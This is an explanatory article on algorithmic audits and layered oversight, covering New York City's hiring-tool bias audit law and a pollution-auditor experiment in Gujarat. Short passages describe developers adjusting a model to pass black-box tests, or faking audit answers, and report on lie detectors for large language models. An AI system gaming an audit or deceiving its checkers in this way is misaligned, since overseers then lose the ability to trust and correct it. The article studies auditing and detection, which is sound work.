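# Layered and decentralised oversight and algorithmic audits of autonomous decision systems

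## What algorithmic audits and layered oversight are

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of decision-making software, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, and it ends in a report. Companies, regulators, academics and journalists audit systems that screen job applicants, score welfare claims, rank posts or drive taxis. An audit is seldom the only safeguard. A company's own staff, an outside auditor, a regulator, a court and a newspaper may each have a chance to notice the same fault. This arrangement is called layered oversight.

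*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the roots of algorithmic auditing to accounting, safety engineering and social science. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety audits grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution. Social scientists use "audit" for a kind of field experiment. In one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious CVs under different names, and CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to draw a callback than those with black-sounding names. Accountants audit mainly to reassure, while the CV experiment was meant to expose discrimination. Algorithmic auditing has inherited both aims, so a reader cannot tell from the word "audit" alone which one an auditor had.

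### Software and what surrounds it

An autonomous decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions or actions with little or no human review of each one. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool. The auditee is whichever of the two an auditor examines.

Researchers call these systems socio-technical because their effects depend on data, staff, procedures and other systems as well as on the model, the part that turns inputs into a score or a choice. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition from the research group AlgorithmWatch that covers the model, the code, the input data and "the entire environment surrounding its use". In a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil, which Mökander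 retells, a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because a data-gathering program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and put an alleged criminal offence in her file. An auditor who tested only the scoring model might well have found nothing wrong with it.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering its errors. Such cases can lead people to look for one defective component to fix. Mökander and colleagues use a borrowed term for this mistake, "the fallacy of the broken part", because most serious accidents come from flaws in what the designers asked the system to do.

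### One audit from start to finish

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from a body in which four British regulators cooperate, gives the example of a supermarket chain that uses facial recognition to judge whether customers are old enough to buy alcohol. Suppose the chain commissions an audit. (The figures below are invented.)

The auditor and the chain first decide which version of the software and which shops to examine, and whether to include what cashiers do after the screen flags a customer. Faults outside this scope will probably stay hidden, however good the later work is.

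They then need an audit standard, the written criteria against which the auditor judges the auditee. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination but sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to choose one. For example, the standard might require that the share of adults whom the software wrongly flags as under age differ by no more than two percentage points between ethnic groups. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends setting the threshold before the test. Afterwards, the auditee has an incentive to prefer one that it passes. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum holds that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can give only advice, not assurance.

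The next step is to settle the auditor's access, which limits the evidence. The auditor may only be allowed to feed in photographs of people of known age and record the answers, or the provider may also hand over training data and the shops their logs. Suppose the photographs show that the software wrongly flags 4% of adults in one group and 9% in another. The gap is five points, so the finding is a failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, lists scope, level of assurance (roughly, how much confidence a reader may place in the report), conclusions, reasoning and recommendations as the contents of a report, and the same list would suit a supermarket audit.

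The auditor can recommend that the provider retrain the software, or that cashiers ask for a document before refusing a sale, but usually cannot order either. People who spoke to the four British regulators complained that action after audits was sometimes insufficient, particularly because those affected had no means of redress. Somebody also has to retest the software after the repair and keep testing it, because some providers retrain their models weekly or even daily, and last month's error rates may not hold for this month's version.

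### Procedures, models and effects

The supermarket's auditor measured outputs, but auditors can examine other things too. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum classifies audits by what they examine. In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation has proper policies and has followed them, including who approved the system, what the risk assessment covered and how often staff overrule it. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the data, the source code and how the developers trained the model. In an empirical audit, the auditor measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what defendants did over two years.

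Audits miss different problems depending on what they examine. An auditor who checks only a company's paperwork can miss a discriminatory model. One who measures effects can show that a problem exists but generally not why, and one who studies only the model will miss what happens when real staff use it with real data. This last gap seems to be the widest in practice. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57% of the measures that researchers had proposed for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3% the full system. They also screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how the parts of a system work together. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying one. Aircraft certifiers follow a stricter rule that a fault arising at the level of the whole system needs a test at that level.

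Some harm arises from interactions among several systems or people, and an auditor who tests one system alone may miss it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that some algorithms adapt to the responses of other algorithms, and that testing them in isolation may not reproduce this behaviour. Pricing software, discussed in a later section, is the standard example.

### Who audits, and who pays

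In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a party with a business interest, such as a customer who wants to know what it is buying, examines the organisation. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an outsider independent of both.

Bogen considers self-assessment useful because insiders know where to look and can see nearly everything, and especially because it leaves a paper trail for others. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government agencies, warns that auditors inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review.

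Auditors described as "third party" also differ in how independent they are. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls and pays them. Self-review scores 0, and a second team under the same management scores 1. A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays scores 2, and they place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits there. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the auditee, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays it, and it has access rights it can enforce. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat directly addresses whether the step from 2 to 3 changes what auditors report. Some reformers would add accreditation, in which a supervising body formally recognises an auditor as competent and independent.

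### Levels of access

Independence is of little use to an auditor without access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Error rates on chosen cases; whether certain inputs provoke bad outputs |
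| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probabilities behind an answer | The same, with a better-aimed search for failures |
| White-box | The model's full internals, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks; the mechanism behind a behaviour; dormant harmful abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents, internal test results, details of use | Whether data or method caused a fault; whether the developer's own safeguards were adequate |

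Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other kinds. The distinction matters in practice because white-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. The same paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is far from enough, because there are too many possible inputs to test and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

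How much deeper access helps seems to depend on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained more than 3,000 small yes-or-no classifiers, then trained other programs to audit them with varying amounts of access, queries and computing power. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing program was large enough to use them. This is unsurprising, since the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

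In another task, the developer cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. Auditing programs that saw only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries they made, and improved only when they could see the model's internals. The classifiers used only five artificial inputs each, far fewer than a commercial hiring tool would, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Still, they suggest that black-box access can be enough to measure discrimination when the organisation being audited is honest, but fails when its honesty is in doubt.

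Full access has limits too. Goyal and colleagues also built lie detectors for four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors with the most access and data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

### The usual layers

In layered oversight, a layer is a body or procedure that can detect or correct a fault. The human reviewer, such as a caseworker who can overrule a score, is closest to the decision. Internal controls come next, and include tests before launch, complaint records and an internal audit team. The outside auditor can examine only what a contract or statute gives them access to.

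A regulator can usually demand more, and can impose penalties. Australia's competition regulator inspected the booking site Trivago's algorithms and revealed that they favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Courts act only when somebody brings a case, but they can compel disclosure and strike down a decision or sometimes a whole scheme.

Researchers, journalists and the people affected by a system's decisions often have the least access to it but don't need anyone's permission to audit it. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* created 100 automated accounts to watch videos on TikTok and work out what its recommendation algorithm learned about them. Affected people have evidence that others lack, since they know their own circumstances and can tell when a decision about them is based on false information.

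Oversight is layered when several checks apply to the same fault, and decentralised when several bodies share it and none of them commands all the others. The two often go together, but a bank whose reviewers, risk managers and internal auditors all answer to one chief executive has layered oversight that is not decentralised. The British forum is decentralised because its members are separate regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, each with its own legal powers. However, a fault within only one regulator's remit gets only one regulatory check.

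### What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

Lawmakers often rely heavily on the first layer. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as it is made from those who correct it afterwards. Laux argues for designing institutions on the assumption that both kinds of overseer will sometimes lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

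An experiment by researchers at the European Commission and a Spanish university supports his caution. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in twelve pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some worked alone. Others were given advice from an AI and told which type it was. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, but not bias by nationality, and human review did not stop the generic AI's discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests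 before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Researchers still disagree about how strong the bias is among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, and suggests that many earlier participants, who were paid by the task online, had no reason to try hard. By contrast, the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, whose accuracy fell significantly when the AI's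 suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

Even an attentive reviewer may lack the authority to disagree, or fear the consequences if the machine turns out to be right. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally makes but the system's recommendation steers. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of a suspect's risk of reoffending. Reviewers also see only one case at a time. A tool that rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men can produce a plausible reason for every rejection, so the pattern shows only when someone compares rejection rates across many cases.

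### The arithmetic of several checks

Every layer of oversight misses some faults, so adding layers helps only if they miss different ones. Suppose three layers each catch 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of faults escape all three.

Now suppose that 20% of faults lie in a shared blind spot, a kind of fault that several layers miss for the same reason, for example because all of them rely on the same company data. Each layer still catches 60% of the rest. Every fault in the blind spot escapes, along with 6.4% of the remaining 80%:

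0.20 + 0.80 × 0.064 = 0.251

About 25% of faults now get through, nearly four times as many as before. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a general formula from reliability engineering, in which the share of faults that get through is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Here γ is the share of faults in the blind spot, q is the chance that one layer misses a fault outside it, and k is the number of layers.

| Layers | Faults that escape, independent layers | Faults that escape, 20% in a shared blind spot |
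|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 21% |

The right-hand column can never fall below 20%, the share of faults in the blind spot. Part of the difference between the columns arises because each layer in the right-hand one catches 60% of the faults outside the blind spot, which is only 48% of all faults. If each layer instead caught 75% of the faults outside the blind spot, or 60% of all faults, three layers would still let 21% through. Adding a fourth layer that reads the same company data to the column's original three reduces the share that escapes from 25% to 22%. A fourth layer with its own source of evidence, which catches 60% of all faults including those in the blind spot, reduces it to 10%.

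The 60% and 20% figures are illustrative, but shared failure is well documented. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More recently, researchers found that the votes of nine AI models from seven families, used as a panel of judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Even layers with nothing in common will miss some of the same faults because those faults are hard to see, so 6.4% is optimistic.

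### When one check weakens another

The formula also treats each layer's catch rate as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know somebody else has checked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects, correctly for most of the session, until it missed five. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3, so the second group missed about twice as many (34% against 16%). Both groups took their time and uncovered almost all of each board, so a supervisor who judged diligence by time spent and area covered would have noticed little wrong.

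Students who check work after a reliable robot may put in less effort because they trust machines or because they feel less responsible, and the experiment does not separate the two. Cymek and colleagues cite a similar result for pairs of people who checked chemical products in turn. The first checker's reliability appears to matter. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier researchers found no drop in effort when the first partner was only moderately reliable. If so, the risk is greatest where the first checker has a reputation for reliability.

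Regulators and auditors have the same incentive, although comparing public bodies to circuit boards is a stretch. A regulator with few inspectors may pass over a company that has a clean audit, while the auditor may accept the company's internal tests because it assumes a regulator could always demand the originals. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum acknowledges that regulators lose some control when they delegate monitoring to third parties, and suggests using third-party audits to complement regulators' own assessments rather than replace them.

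## Hiring tools in New York City: audits commissioned by employers

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of software that screens job applicants. The law was the first to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or employees for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants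 can ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer whose tool selects men at twice the rate of women satisfies the law by publishing the figures. The employer may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, but other bodies enforce those laws. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

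The employer, or the vendor that supplies the tool, chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in either company. The department does not approve auditors. This arrangement scores 2 on the 0-to-3 scale of independence described earlier.

### Employers judge whether the law applies

The statute covers software whose score, classification or recommendation "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. The department's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

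Suppose two employers rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a written test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. It needs no audit as long as it rejects nobody on the score alone, even though the program may be equally biased in both places.

Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is exempt, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides that it is. (The EU's AI Act also lets some companies judge whether they are exempt from its stricter rules.) Outsiders cannot see the weights, and recruiters may not follow them. Whatever the weights, an employer does not need an audit to use a program that searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job.

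### Why the duty falls on employers

Most employers that use these tools lease them, and the vendor keeps the model and its training data. Yet Local Law 144 places no duty on the vendor. *Null Compliance* gives two reasons. A city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, and American discrimination law focuses on employers' decisions about workers, for which software companies are not usually directly responsible.

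As a result, the company with the legal duty often cannot give an auditor what a thorough audit needs. The auditor can calculate the required figures from the outcomes alone, but has to trust whoever supplied the records. According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors have struggled to get the data they thought they needed, and published reports typically don't state how much access the auditor had.

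A vendor can also pool records from many customers and arrange one audit for all of them. Employers may rely on this audit if they have contributed their own data or have never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, went into the audit on its website. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one company. If one employer in a pool of ten sets a cut-off score that excludes most Black applicants and the other nine do not, the pooled figures may look acceptable.

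### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group's applicants whom the tool advances. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 200 women (25%) and 90 of 300 men (30%). The women's impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the law firm Seyfarth dates to 1978. It is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. New York uses the same calculation but did not adopt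 the 0.8 threshold.

A ratio of 0.83 seems to clear the line, but with 500 applicants the result could easily be a matter of luck. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. A standard approximation multiplies and divides the ratio by e^(1.96 × s), where

s = √(1/50 − 1/200 + 1/90 − 1/300) = 0.151

The interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.12, so the tool might disadvantage women badly or slightly favour them. Smaller groups make the interval wider, as the first row below shows.

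| Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 1.70 |
| 50 of 200 | 90 of 300 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.12 |
| 3,075 of 12,300 | 3,690 of 12,300 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.87 |

At these selection rates, an auditor would need about 12,300 applicants of each sex to be reasonably sure that the underlying ratio was above 0.8. Few employers have that many for one job, which is the best argument for pooling.

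The city's rules do not require a confidence interval, and the department has not set a test of statistical significance. One of its official examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". For scoring tools, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which gave them an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had not scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

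An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four out of 168 is 2.4%, which is above that threshold. *Null Compliance* found that published reports omitted a fifth of impact ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups. An auditor who published every ratio with its uncertainty interval would avoid both false precision and omissions.

### What the ratio leaves out

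The required audit does not cover disability, age or pregnancy. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have a ratio near 1.00 for every group in the report.

The ratio also does not measure whether a tool picks people who will do the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. The federal guidelines, as the National Law Review explains, set out how an employer can show that a selection method with an adverse impact is nonetheless job-related and consistent with business necessity, but Local Law 144 has no such step.

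For scoring tools, the median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and eight are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

Missing data can matter even more. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several those applicants far outnumbered the rest. If the earlier example of 200 women and 300 men also included 100 women who had not stated their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the women's true selection rate would be 50/300 and their impact ratio 0.56. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and 70% of the ratios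 could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same make-up as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor without enough real records may use "test data", for which the department has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In some of these, the auditor had invented applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results may have been unrelated to how the tool treats people.

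### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* reports the first systematic search for these audits, carried out in October and November 2023. For the study, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites. The researchers drew the employers largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

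The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply. It may also have an audit but be hiding it, either on an obscure page or by not publishing it at all. Only some of these explanations involve a violation. Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

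The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed its behaviour in a way that no published audit would show.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and no federal body has promised employers any protection in return. The penalty for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with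 ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

The later and larger study by Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier study arises because this figure counts audits with a low ratio, not individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as nine in 386 implies, and the ratios vary independently, a report with 30 of them has about an even chance of including at least one. Some low ratios will also occur by chance when groups are small, even if the tool is fair. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, while the rest showed no clear pattern. Without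 confidence intervals, readers cannot easily tell bias from chance variation.

Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have let their audits lapse or stopped using the tools, so null compliance affects yearly renewals too.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

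The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has proved. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists their subjects as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Still, the difference between the two counts suggests that the department did not know what to look for.

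The department found the 32 companies it checked in publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. These employers had already published an audit, so even a careful reading of those audits could not have revealed an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

The department relied on complaints about those employers. The state auditors tested this by calling the city's general information and complaint line, 311, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

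Even if the telephone line had worked perfectly, the department might not have received many complaints. In its guidance, the department asks people to name the tool and describe any notice they received, but an applicant rejected by an undisclosed tool may not know that it exists. An applicant also cannot tell from one rejection how whole groups of applicants fared.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but the Comptroller found that it did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating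 AI in Employment Decisions*).

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint forms, better-trained staff and closer reviews of audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had found. The first two steps would have been the most likely to uncover employers that had published nothing. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows it. The department cited its limited resources.

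### Enforcement in 2026

The department's leadership changed in January 2026, when Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (Gibson Dunn, April 2026) describes his first cases, which concerned hidden fees, pay for delivery workers and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees. It lists no case about a bias audit. In October the department proposed a rule on AI in customer service that would give customers the option of talking to a person (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026).

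Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 has become more plausible. By November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm counts algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. More staff would help the department with the audits it can see, but to find the others it would have to reverse its position and search for violations without waiting for complaints.

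The federal rule of thumb behind the impact ratio has lost official support. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for practices with a discriminatory effect. The federal employment regulator also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, a change projected to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's rules contain their own formula, so auditors would presumably keep calculating the ratio. But Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of a bad ratio to other laws, so publishing one will matter less if federal agencies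 stop acting on such ratios.

### The case for the law as a first step

Supporters can reasonably reply that somebody had to go first. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written by the research institute Data & Society while the rules were still in draft, described the law as one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents it as an example of cities and states acting without broad national legislation. The law created paid work for auditors in a field that had little, and it put figures on the public record that employers had kept to themselves. Without those figures, nobody could have shown how often demographic data is missing or how differently auditors interpret the same simple formula.

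A weak audit can do harm if people mistake it for a strong one. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. A vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias.

Other legislatures have so far adopted only parts of New York's approach. Cunningham and Witt trace Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, partly to New York's. The Connecticut law requires employers to tell applicants about a tool and the data it uses but does not require an audit, though courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 also requires notice, and it prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. New York's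 law has no such prohibition, but Illinois does not require the yearly measurement that might reveal a violation.

Gerchick and colleagues would keep the audits and strengthen them. Their ten recommendations include a public repository, a ban on overwriting old reports, better access for auditors, and a duty to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. Registration would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching, but it would not end null compliance on its own, because an employer that considered its tool exempt would not register. The city could close that gap by requiring employers to declare every program that scores or ranks applicants, and to state how much weight the score carries if they claim an exemption.

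## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, about half of which had to use auditors they had neither chosen nor paid. The four economists who ran it could repeat the auditors' measurements and so check whether auditors go easy on the companies that hire them. Outsiders usually cannot do this with New York's published bias audits. The experiment involved no software, but writers on algorithmic audits, such as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Outsider Oversight*, cite it as evidence that auditors should be independent.

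### The ordinary system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant in the category the study covered hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

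The system had several safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them only as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator was not following up on them, but the court refused.

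### What the economists changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system, while 240 stayed in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places and arrived unannounced. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
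- From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both systems.

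### Why readings just below the limit reveal misreporting

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it.

Backchecks by a second team did not reproduce this suspicious pattern. They found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. These results count against two innocent explanations. Plants may do just enough to comply because cleaning emissions costs money, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, the second team would have found the same cluster.

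| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to make clients look good would have no reason to overstate a clean plant's pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit cost auditors less than measuring.

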